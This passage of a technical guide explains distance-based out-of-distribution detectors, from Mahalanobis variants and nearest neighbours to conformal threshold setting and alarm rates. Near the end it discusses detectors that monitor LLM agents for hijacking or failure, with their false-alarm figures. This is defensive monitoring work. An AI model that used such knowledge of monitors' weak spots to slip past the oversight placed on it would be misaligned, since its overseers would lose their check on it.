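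The second feature adds 16 to both of Q's distances, so it cancels exactly in the relative score. Moving Q to (0, 20) would raise its squared Mahalanobis distance to 1,600 and leave its relative score at −0.69. Relative distance can therefore miss even an extreme change in a direction that does not separate the classes. If the second feature responds to a failing camera, the operator needs the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If the feature responds to harmless differences in lighting and the likely danger is a new class between the two known ones, the relative score is more useful.

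Cosine distance doesn't work in this example, because a centroid at (0, 0) has no direction. Adding 4 to the second feature of every point solves this and leaves the other three scores unchanged. Q is then at (0, 6), in the same direction as the first centroid at (0, 4), so its cosine distance is 0, while P's is about 0.06. Cosine distance depends on where the origin is, so some detectors first subtract the overall mean from every embedding.

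None of the four measures uses the spread of the unfamiliar inputs. Gomes and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional normal distributions. If the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones in both spread and mean, the Mahalanobis distance reflects only the difference from the familiar mean. To use the difference in spread, an operator would need examples of unfamiliar inputs or a good guess about them. All four measures also miss any unfamiliar input whose embedding coincides with a familiar one.

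### Lee and colleagues' detector

Lee and colleagues chose a shared covariance matrix because of a connection with the softmax classifier. If the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution with the same matrix S, the logarithm of a class's probability density at z is −½ M_c(z) plus a constant. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

M_c(z) = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹z + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is most probable. The other two terms give each class a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. Normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Softmax cancels the first term, but a distance score keeps it, and this term increases as the features become large relative to their spread.

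The argument does not work in reverse, because a softmax classifier can be accurate even if its features are far from normally distributed. Lee and colleagues tested the assumption by assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and pictures of house numbers, this was about as accurate as the original classifier. The test shows that the centroids and the shared matrix separate the known classes well, but it is less informative about unusual embeddings far from every centroid, where a detector depends most on the assumed distribution.

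The full method adds two steps to the plain distance. In the first, the detector calculates how each pixel must change to bring the image closer to its nearest class, shifts every pixel slightly in that direction, and measures the distance again. This tends to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, but it requires access to the network's internal calculations. In the second, the detector measures the distance at several layers and combines the results with weights learned from validation examples.

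In the house-number test, the plain distance detected 54.5% of unfamiliar images. Altering the pixels alone raised this to 92.3%, and combining layers alone raised it to 91.5%, so either step brought most of the improvement.

The method also makes it easy to add a class without retraining the network. The operator computes the new class's centroid and covariance matrix S_new, then updates the shared matrix S to (C × S + S_new)/(C + 1), where C is the previous number of classes. This gives every class equal weight, so the result will differ from a matrix computed directly from all the examples if the classes have very different sizes.

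### Why the length of an embedding distorts the score

Most later studies dropped the altered pixels and the extra layers and measured the plain Mahalanobis distance in the second-to-last layer. The results varied greatly between networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two accurate ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs checked to exclude ImageNet classes. The FPR95 was 31.3% for the vision transformer ViT-B16-augreg and 58.2% for SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the better classifier.

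Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the embeddings. If a class follows a normal distribution in many dimensions, its embeddings should all have nearly the same length. They drew artificial embeddings from the normal distributions fitted to SwinV2-B and found little variation in length. The real embeddings varied far more in length, within classes and between them. Classes also differed in their spread, so one shared matrix described many of them badly.

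As a result, long embeddings got high distance scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the images were familiar. To test this effect, Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2-B embeddings of unfamiliar images by a constant and left those of familiar images unchanged. The detector caught every unfamiliar image when the lengths were doubled and none when they were halved. It also caught none when the constant was zero, which turned each unfamiliar image's embedding into the same list of zeros, with no information about the image.

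A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a class has its centroid at (10, 0), with a variance of 16 in the first feature, because lengths vary, and 1 in the second. An unfamiliar input at (7, 7) points in a quite different direction, and its squared distance, scaled by these variances, is about 49.6. If its embedding were one fifth as long, at (1.4, 1.4), the squared distance would be about 6.6. The large variance in the first feature reduces the effect of the missing length, and the difference in the second feature has fallen from 7 to 1.4.

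The fix is to divide every embedding by its own length before doing anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The operator computes the centroids and the covariance matrix from the scaled reference set, and the detector scales each new input in the same way. Both versions of the unfamiliar input then end up at about (0.71, 0.71). Müller and Hein named this method Mahalanobis++. Unlike cosine distance, it corrects for the spread in each direction, which remains valuable after scaling. On NINCO, Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR95 than cosine similarity for 42 of 44 models. For SwinV2-B, its FPR95 was 31.3%, compared with 45.9% for cosine similarity.

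Scaling also made the classes more similar in spread and distributed false alarms more evenly among them. When the SwinV2-B detector rejected 5% of familiar images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after.

### Results on 44 ImageNet models

Müller and Hein tested the fix on 44 publicly available models with ImageNet as the familiar data. The unfamiliar images came from two near OOD datasets (NINCO and SSB-hard) and three far ones (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). Scaling lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and raised the average AUROC from 89.1% to 91.2%. It improved FPR95 for 41 of the 44 models.

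| Model | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| EVA02-L14 | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B16-augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L16-augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The SwinV2-B and augreg models in the table were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The contrastive ResNet-50, which was trained to place images of the same class close together, improved far more than any other model. Without that model, the average improvement would still be about 6.6 percentage points, so the overall result does not depend on it. Müller and Hein also tested eight networks on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

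Scaling made the last three models in the table worse. The two augreg models had trained with a particular combination of image alterations and regularisation. Their embeddings already had similar lengths, so scaling had little to correct and may have removed some useful information. The similar lengths come from the training, not the network's design. Scaling improved a model with the same design and first stage of training, but different fine-tuning, from 54.2% to 38.2%.

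Scaling lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's FPR95 on near OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4%, but raised it on far ones from 32.2% to 43.0%. Kim and Yoon obtained a very different result for a ResNet-50 on the same five datasets, with scaling reducing the average FPR95 from 83.9% to 45.1%. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of the network, and may have stabilised the covariance matrix differently. An operator should therefore test scaling on the exact model in use.

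Scaling also weakens the case for relative Mahalanobis distance. Without scaling, the relative distance had a lower average FPR95 than the ordinary distance on near OOD images (58.8% against 62.5%) but a slightly higher one on far OOD images (30.5% against 29.1%). With scaling, the ordinary distance was marginally better on near images (52.9% against 53.3%) and clearly better on far ones (23.0% against 29.3%). Much of the relative distance's benefit may therefore have come from compensating for uneven vector lengths.

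An average FPR95 of 34.9% means the detector still accepts about a third of the images labeled unfamiliar. Some of these labels are wrong, because most of the five datasets contain a few pictures of ImageNet classes. But even on NINCO, the average was 42.9% after scaling, down from 53.8%.

### Black, single-colour and noise images

The plain Mahalanobis distance often misses a completely black image, which a distance detector ought to catch easily. Images with little variation tend to produce weak responses in a network and therefore short embeddings, which get low scores. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple artificial images of this sort, including single colours and kinds of noise, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images.

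SwinV2-B failed 10 of the 17 tests before scaling and none afterwards. A transformer based on CLIP went from 14 failures to none. Scaling was less reliable across all 39 models, 20 of which still failed at least one test. ConvNeXt-B improved only from 16 failures to 15, and DeiT3-B16 got worse, going from 14 to 15. An operator whose camera might fail can easily add black and single-colour frames to the test data, and can just as easily build a separate rule that rejects such frames before they reach the model.

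### Using the distances to all classes

The scores so far use the distance to the nearest class and discard the distances to all the others. Kim and Yoon observed that these contain useful information. A familiar input usually lies close to one centroid and far from the rest, so its distances vary widely. An unfamiliar input is more often at a similar distance from many centroids. Their detector, MahaVar, subtracts a multiple of this variance from the Mahalanobis++ score:

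score(z) = min_c M_c(ẑ) − α × Var_c[M_c(ẑ)]

Var_c is the variance across classes, and α sets its weight. Suppose one input has squared distances of 8, 30, 30 and 30 from four classes, and another has 8, 12, 12 and 12. Both inputs have the same nearest distance, but their variances are 90.75 and 3. With α = 0.05, the scores are about 3.5 and 7.9, so the second input counts as more unfamiliar.

The reasoning is clearest under neural collapse, when all centroids are equally far apart. If K is the straight-line distance between any two of them, an input at one centroid has a squared distance of 0 from its own class and K² from each of the other C − 1. The variance of these squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C². Kim and Yoon prove that the variance for familiar inputs stays near this value if they lie close enough to their centroids. They also prove that the variance is lower for unfamiliar inputs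 if their embeddings do not point strongly towards or away from any centroid. This second condition depends on inputs that the operator has not seen, so nobody can check it in advance.

On ImageNet, MahaVar lowered the average FPR95 across three networks from 47.4% with Mahalanobis++ to 44.7%, and raised the AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6%. The FPR95 fell from 49.6% to 45.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.3% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100. The variance helps only when added to the nearest distance. On its own, it had an AUROC of only 59.9% on ImageNet, compared with 50% for guessing.

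The gain also depended on the network. The AUROC rose by about 1.2 percentage points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have 2,048 and 1,024 features, but by only 0.3 points for ViT-B, which has 768. A thousand centroids need at least 999 dimensions to be equally far apart, so ViT-B's centroids cannot have the equal spacing that the reasoning depends on. ViT-B's FPR95 was 48.5% with MahaVar, almost the same as the 48.4% with the Mahalanobis distance without scaling.

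SCALE, which amplifies the features before computing a confidence score, outperformed MahaVar on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 38.3% compared with 41.3%. But on Swin-B, SCALE's FPR95 was 87.6% and MahaVar's was 44.5%, so SCALE would have been a poor choice for an operator who later switched from ResNet-50 to Swin-B.

Choosing the weight α requires unfamiliar examples. Kim and Yoon selected it using validation images from OpenImage-O, which was also one of the five test sources for ImageNet. Average FPR95 also fell on iNaturalist, from 22.2% to 16.1%, but rose slightly on Textures, from 35.3% to 35.8%. Increasing α from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced ResNet-50's validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. Kim and Yoon also tried a ratio-based version, which has no α to tune. Its FPR95 on ResNet-50 was 40.0%, slightly better than the tuned version's 41.3%.

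## Using several prototypes or nearest neighbours

The scores in the previous section use a single centroid for each class, which fails when a class has separate clusters. Suppose the class "invoice" contains printed and handwritten invoices in equal numbers, and their embeddings gather around (−5, 0) and (5, 0). The centroid is (0, 0), where no invoice lies. An unfamiliar input at (0, 0) gets a distance score of 0, the lowest possible, while a typical invoice gets about 5. Mahalanobis distance doesn't help, because it is also zero at the mean, whatever the covariance matrix. With a prototype in each cluster, the unfamiliar input scores 5 and a typical invoice scores close to 0.

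### Prototypes from k-means

The simplest way to find such prototypes is k-means clustering.

1. The operator chooses the number of prototypes, k, and the algorithm places them at random.
2. The algorithm assigns every stored embedding to its nearest prototype.
3. It moves each prototype to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

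The operator can cluster each class separately or cluster the whole reference set without labels. The clusters depend on the algorithm's starting positions, so it is sensible to run it several times and keep the run with the tightest clusters. An input's distance score is its distance to the nearest prototype.

The best number of prototypes can exceed the number of labels. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) applied k-means to human activity recognition data and found that the best number of clusters was larger than the number of activities multiplied by the number of body positions. Mahalanobis and cosine distance were not significantly better than Euclidean distance.

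Extra clusters made less difference for the image classifiers in *Is it all a cluster game?* (Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues, 2022). In a network trained with CIFAR-10 labels, ten k-means clusters largely reproduced the ten classes, and using more hardly changed detection. For an encoder trained without labels, a single cluster worked best. The radius containing 95% of a cluster's training examples was almost 2.5 times as large for the widest cluster as for the tightest, so a single threshold will be too strict for some clusters and too loose for others. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues therefore also tried comparing an input's distance from a cluster with the distances of the cluster's own examples.

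Prototypes need little memory. With 1,000 classes, 2,048 features and four bytes per number, one centroid per class takes about 8 megabytes and ten prototypes per class take about 82 megabytes. The detector computes one distance per prototype.

Odd examples can pull a prototype away from its cluster or get a prototype of their own, so that the detector accepts more inputs like them. The operator should check the examples in very small clusters. Wrong labels do less harm. If some dogs are labelled "cat", clustering may put a cat prototype among the dogs, but dogs are familiar inputs anyway.

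### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the embeddings as a weighted sum of K normal distributions, called components, each with its own mean and covariance matrix:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, S₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, S_K)

The weights π add up to 1. The usual fitting method resembles k-means but lets an example belong partly to several components. It alternates between estimating how likely each component is to have produced each example and recomputing the means, covariance matrices and weights from those estimates. The distance score can be −log p(z) or the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component.

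The operator has to choose K, the form of the covariance matrices and usually a way to reduce the number of features. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, built a mixture for a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They reduced the embeddings to 64 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then fitted three components from five random starts, with shrinkage. A single component missed part of the structure, while more than three fitted noise without improving accuracy. (By contrast, *GEM* (2025), a detector for agents that operate screens, fits its mixture to distances from one centroid.)

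Lookup takes no more computation as the reference set grows. Three mixture components in 64 dimensions require storing only about 6,400 numbers, plus the projection that reduces the features. Without the reduction, each covariance matrix for 2,048 features would have about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) shows the risk of estimating so many entries. Its mixture with full covariance matrices was the best version on CIFAR-10 but did surprisingly poorly on ImageNet, where a version with simpler, diagonal matrices was best at detecting near OOD images.

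A few stray examples can stretch a component until it covers the empty space between them and the rest. A component can also collapse onto a handful of nearly identical examples, so that its covariance matrix has no inverse. Covariance shrinkage prevents the collapse from making the matrix non-invertible, but it doesn't prevent the stretching.

### Distance to the k-th nearest example

The operator can also keep every embedding instead of summarizing them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*.

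1. The operator scales every reference embedding to length one and stores it.
2. The detector scales the new embedding in the same way and computes its Euclidean distance to every stored one.
3. It sorts the distances and returns the k-th smallest as the distance score.

Here k is the number of neighbours, not of prototypes. The score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, and it handles the two invoice clusters even if nobody knows there are two. It is also a rough measure of density, since a distant k-th neighbour means the region around the input is sparsely populated. If N is the number of stored examples and V is the volume of a ball around the input that just reaches the k-th neighbour, the density near the input is about (k − 1)/(N × V).

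A larger k protects against odd examples in the reference set. Suppose the set contains one corrupted scan, and a new corrupted scan has the same embedding. With k = 1, the new scan's score is 0. With k = 10, its score is the distance to the tenth-nearest example, which is probably a proper invoice far away. But if a rare kind of invoice has only six examples and k is 10, its tenth neighbour always lies in another cluster, and the detector may raise false alarms. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, and reduced k in proportion when they stored fewer examples.

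The table compares the score with Mahalanobis distance on two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with contrastive. It gives the FPR95 averaged over four sources of unfamiliar images and the total time per image.

| ImageNet detector | Ordinary training | Contrastive training | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.4% | 63.2% | 28–36 ms |
| Nearest neighbours, all examples | 54.7% | 38.5% | about 10 ms |
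| Nearest neighbours, random 1% | 54.3% | 39.2% | 7 ms |

The random 1% of the embeddings did about as well as the full set. A million embeddings of 2,048 numbers take about 8 gigabytes of memory, while 1% of them take 82 megabytes, the same as ten prototypes per class. Searching the smaller set added no measurable time to the classifier's 7 milliseconds. A random sample may still leave out a rare kind of input, and an average over common benchmarks won't reveal that.

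The advantage of nearest neighbours over Mahalanobis distance varies. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, nearest neighbours had the lower average FPR95 (29.2% against 37.9%), but Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five test sets, including house numbers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found only a small difference on ImageNet, with 38.9% for nearest neighbours and 41.8% for SSD, which uses Mahalanobis distance. Results also depend on scaling, which lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbours by 61 percentage points in one of Sun and colleagues' tests. In Müller and Hein's comparison, Mahalanobis++, which adds scaling to Mahalanobis distance, beat nearest neighbours.

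The nearest-neighbour score doesn't use labels, but wrong labels can still make it less accurate by harming the network that produces the embeddings. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 image classifiers, most of them on partly wrong labels, and tested 20 detectors on each. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the best AUROC for nearest neighbours fell from 93.6% with correct labels to 90.1% with 9% wrong labels and 86.3% with 40%. For Mahalanobis distance, it fell from 96.1% to 87.9% and 86.7%. With 40% wrong labels, both still did better than the classifier's confidence, which scored 82.5%. Mahalanobis distance worked better with statistics from the large mislabelled training set than with those from a small set with correct labels, so an operator should not discard most of the data to get clean labels.

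### Training classes to spread over a sphere

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents CIDER, which trains the network itself to produce embeddings that suit a distance score. Every embedding z and class prototype μ has length one, so they all lie on a sphere. Training minimises two penalties.

The compactness penalty for an example of class c is

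−log [exp(z · μ_c / τ) / the sum over all classes j of exp(z · μ_j / τ)]

The loss for a training example is small when its embedding points towards the prototype of its own class and away from the others. The setting τ, here 0.1, controls how strongly differences in direction affect the loss. The dispersion penalty for class i is the logarithm of the average of exp(μ_i · μ_j / τ) over all other classes j, and it is small when the prototypes point in different directions. After each training example, the method moves the prototype of its class slightly towards the new embedding and rescales it to length one.

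On CIFAR-10, the average angle between prototypes was 87.5° after CIDER training, compared with 75.5° after contrastive training and 67.2° after ordinary training. Full neural collapse would give about 96°. On CIFAR-100, CIDER lowered the average FPR95 of nearest neighbours to 46.9%, from 60.2% with contrastive training. Mahalanobis distance on the same CIDER embeddings did slightly better, at 44.4%. CIDER uses the prototypes only in training, and the nearest-neighbour detector still looks up stored examples, so CIDER saves no memory.

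The benefit of the dispersion penalty depends on which unfamiliar images are tested. Adding it raised the average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%, but on photographs of places the AUROC fell from 79.6% to 73.4%. In the near OOD tests in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), CIDER's average FPR95 was 77.9%, almost the same as the 78.3% for nearest neighbours after contrastive training.

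CIDER also has only one prototype per class, so training pushes printed and handwritten invoices towards the same point. PALM, the method in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), gives each class the same fixed number of prototypes and lets an example belong partly to several. Peng and colleagues vary the number during training by splitting prototypes whose examples are unusually spread out, and later removing those that lie too close to another class relative to the other prototypes of their own class. On CIFAR-100, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, fewer than two per class. Their method had an average FPR95 of 25.3%, compared with 33.4% for PALM and 47.0% for CIDER.

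This result depends heavily on the threshold for splitting prototypes. The method splits a prototype when its variance exceeds 2.0 times the class average, and changing that factor to 1.9 or 2.1 raised the FPR95 to 36.7% or 38.6%, both worse than PALM. The reported figure comes from the best of the settings tried. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, the method accepted 90.0% of them as familiar, compared with 84.1% for nearest neighbours after contrastive training.

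All these methods require labels and access to the training process. A mislabelled example pulls its embedding towards the wrong class throughout training, and deleting it from the reference set later does not undo the effect.

### Why distance is less informative in high dimensions

With many features, the nearest and farthest stored examples can be almost equally far from a new input. A squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. If the features are independent and equally variable, the sum's average grows in proportion to the number of features d, but its standard deviation grows only with √d. For random points in a cube with sides of length 1, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 84% of its average in two dimensions and 2.6% in 2,048 dimensions.

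Irrelevant features can therefore hide a relevant difference. Suppose an unfamiliar input differs from a stored example by 5 in one feature, which adds 25 to the squared distance. If 20 other features vary at random with a variance of 1, they add about 40, give or take 13, so the extra 25 is noticeable. With 2,000 such features, they add about 4,000, give or take 126, and the extra 25 is too small to distinguish from random variation.

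More data barely improves nearest-neighbour density estimates when embeddings have many features. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove an upper bound on the estimate's error. Part of that bound grows with (k/N)^(1/d), where k is the number of neighbours, N the number of examples and d the number of features. With k = 200 and N = 50,000, this term is 0.58 for 10 features and 0.984 for 342. Ten times as many examples would lower the second figure only to 0.977. Real embeddings vary mainly in a limited number of directions, so the problem is milder than the formula suggests, and nearest neighbours remain useful with 2,048 features.

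Ghosal and colleagues' solution, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, changes how the network is trained. The network adds up only the largest weighted features for each class, for example the top quarter, rather than all of them as an ordinary classifier does. It therefore learns to recognise each class from a small set of features, which can differ between classes and inputs. After training, the detector uses the ordinary nearest-neighbour score on the whole embedding.

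On CIFAR-100, this lowered the average FPR95 from 47.2% to 31.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as near OOD, FPR95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%, although a confidence-based score from an ordinary classifier achieved 50.6%. Keeping about 25% of the features worked best, while keeping only 5% removed useful information. Choosing the features at random gave 42.2% on CIFAR-100, so it matters which features are kept. With Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 fell only slightly, from 56.9% to 55.1%.

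An operator with a frozen encoder can't use this method, but can reduce the features with principal component analysis, as Izzo and colleagues did. The reduction may remove the directions in which an unfamiliar input differs most from familiar ones.

### Limiting extreme stored values

Extreme values in the stored embeddings can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Liu and colleagues found that these values were, on average, closer to the values of near out-of-distribution (OOD) images than to the values of familiar images. Their method, Feature Bank Enhancement, limits the stored values of each feature separately.

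1. The operator computes the feature's mean and how far each stored value lies from it.
2. The operator chooses a limit that covers most of these deviations, for instance 95%.
3. The operator moves every stored value beyond the limit back to it, and leaves new inputs unchanged.

If the limits for a feature are −2 and 2, a stored value of 6 becomes 2. An unfamiliar input with a value of 6 then differs from that example by 4 in this feature instead of 0. The method changes far more than a few odd examples, because limiting 5% of the values in each of 2,048 features alters about 100 numbers in the average embedding.

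With ImageNet as the familiar data, the limits lowered the FPR95 of nearest neighbours by 5.65 percentage points on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The best results came from adding the limits to NNGuide, which also uses the classifier's score. Its average FPR95 over five datasets fell from 27.9% to 25.3%, and its FPR95 on iNaturalist fell from 12.2% to 8.7%. SSD improved much less with the limits. They added less than five seconds to a nearest-neighbour test run of 258 seconds.

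Liu and colleagues classify iNaturalist as near OOD, but Müller and Hein classify it as far, so the study is weak evidence for harder cases such as NINCO. The limits can also distort a rare but legitimate cluster. If 3% of the reference photographs show pets at night and have extreme values in some feature, the method moves those stored values towards the daytime ones, so new night photographs will look less familiar. The operator should check false alarms on rare groups before and after applying the limits.

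### Choosing a method

Which method to try first depends on the number of examples and the shape of the classes. The boundaries in the table are rough, and the procedure for comparing embeddings works equally well for comparing these methods.

| Reference set | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 examples per class | One centroid per class, with a shared and strongly shrunk covariance matrix |
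| Dozens or more per class, each class in one compact cluster | Mahalanobis++ |
| Dozens or more per class, a few separate clusters in each | k-means prototypes, or a mixture after reducing the features |
| Hundreds or more per class, irregular or unknown shapes | Nearest neighbours, on a sample if memory is short |

CIDER and the subspace method are worth considering only if the operator is going to train the network anyway.

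A person who reviews an alarm may want to see the most similar known case. A nearest-neighbour method finds that case directly, and the reviewer can see it if the operator has kept the original inputs and is allowed to show them. A centroid usually doesn't correspond to any real invoice or photograph. An operator who prefers centroids or a mixture can still store the individual embeddings and search them only after an alarm, when a slower lookup matters less.

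## Setting the threshold and responding to an alarm

A distance score ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar but has no natural cut-off. A squared Mahalanobis distance of 900 may be ordinary with one encoder and extreme with another, so the operator sets the threshold from the scores of familiar inputs. The operator also has to decide what the system should do when an input's score exceeds the threshold.

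### Reading off the threshold

1. The operator keeps some familiar examples out of the reference set. These form the calibration set.
2. The operator builds the detector from the reference set and scores every calibration example.
3. The operator chooses a tolerated false-alarm rate α, such as 5%.
4. The operator sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scores and α = 5%, it is the 950th.
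5. The detector flags every new input that scores above the threshold. An input that ties with it passes.
6. The operator runs the detector on familiar inputs collected later and checks that it flags about 5% of them.

The reference examples can't serve as calibration examples because their scores are too low. In a nearest-neighbour detector, for instance, each one is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

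The same rule can be written as a conformal p-value, which gives each input's rank among the calibration scores:

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, p is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. The detector flags the input if p is at most α. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) computes p this way. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) instead counts the scores that are no higher than the new one, because in that paper a low score means the input is unfamiliar.

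If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest. This holds for any distance score and any distribution of embeddings. But as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out, a detector still needs a good score to catch outliers. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of familiar inputs look at least this unusual, not that the input has a 1% chance of being familiar.

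With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 examples, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected, and that an unlucky set can give too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. Having more examples than the minimum reduces this risk. For a target of 5%, the standard deviation of the true rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 examples and 0.7 with 999. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of operators, such as 90%, but a detector that uses them can miss more unfamiliar inputs.

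### When familiar inputs change or repeat

The guarantee depends on familiar inputs continuing to come from the same source. If an office buys a new scanner, ordinary invoices may all score higher than before, and the false-alarm rate will rise. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured this effect in 96 settings with image, text and document encoders. Detectors calibrated on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate flagged 19.4% of familiar test inputs, while those calibrated on held-out test data flagged 10.0%. Correcting for a shift in the mean did not help, because the training and test data differed in spread.

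One remedy is to weight some calibration scores more heavily than others when computing the threshold, as *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) does with learned weights. A simpler version would give recent scores the most weight.

Calibrating on many inputs from the same users causes a different problem. If 1,000 calibration invoices come from ten customers, they may give little more information than ten independent observations, because each customer's invoices resemble each other. Every invoice from an eleventh customer may then set off an alarm. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) restores the guarantee for repeated measurements by treating each source, here a customer, as a group. Customers must then be interchangeable with each other, and so must the invoices within each customer, but invoices from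 different customers need not be. In practice, the operator should hold out whole customers for calibration instead of single invoices.

A calibration set may also contain unfamiliar inputs that nobody noticed. Suppose 10 of the 999 examples are medical reports filed as invoices, and they have the ten highest scores. With α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, so a new medical report raises an alarm only if it scores higher than the lowest of these ten. Bashari and colleagues show that such contamination usually lowers the false-alarm rate and makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs. Deleting the highest scores without checking them has the opposite effect, because some come from unusual but genuine invoices. They recommend having a person check the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50 of them, and deleting only the confirmed outliers.

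### How many alarms are right

Most alarms can be false even when the detector is fairly good, because familiar inputs usually far outnumber unfamiliar ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%, meaning it misses 20% of unfamiliar inputs when the threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar ones. At that threshold it catches 80 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. With the same detector and threshold, the share of correct alarms would rise to 64% if 10% of the inputs were unfamiliar and fall below 2% if only 0.1% were.

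AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 87.9% that raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of the runs were attacks. The result also depended on which harmless runs were in the test, with about 12% of alarms correct when these were all ordinary runs and about 4% when they were all difficult cases.

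Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the same problem with a distance detector for customer-service agents. The detector measures how far the agent's internal features lie from their mean in successful runs, and adds a distance for the text and a check for tool errors. It is meant to find failed runs, which need not involve unfamiliar inputs. In their test, 87% of the runs had failed, so nearly 98% of alarms were correct. The table shows their calculations for more realistic failure rates.

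| False-alarm rate | Failed runs caught | Alarms that are right if 5% of runs fail | Alarms that are right if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.2% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 57.6% | 38% | 10% |

One recommendation is to choose the threshold based on how many alarms staff can handle. If a team can check 50 alarms per 10,000 inputs, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.5%. The operator should then measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector still catches at that setting.

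### False alarms over many steps

An agent may compute a distance score at every step of a task, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a normal task has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the detector would interrupt 64% of such tasks (1 − 0.95²⁰). To interrupt only 5% of them, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.26% (1 − 0.95^(1/20)).

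Real steps are not independent. If a user's screen has an unusual layout, all 20 steps may score high together. False alarms then cluster in fewer tasks, and a limit of 0.26% per step is stricter than necessary. An operator can avoid this by calibrating on whole tasks:

1. The operator runs the agent on n familiar tasks and records the highest score in each.
2. The operator reads the threshold off these n scores in the usual way.
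3. In a new task, the detector raises an alarm at the first step that scores above the threshold.

A task has a step above the threshold exactly when the task's highest score is above the threshold, so the guarantee now covers the whole task. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this method for robots and notes that only the runs have to be interchangeable, not the steps within them.

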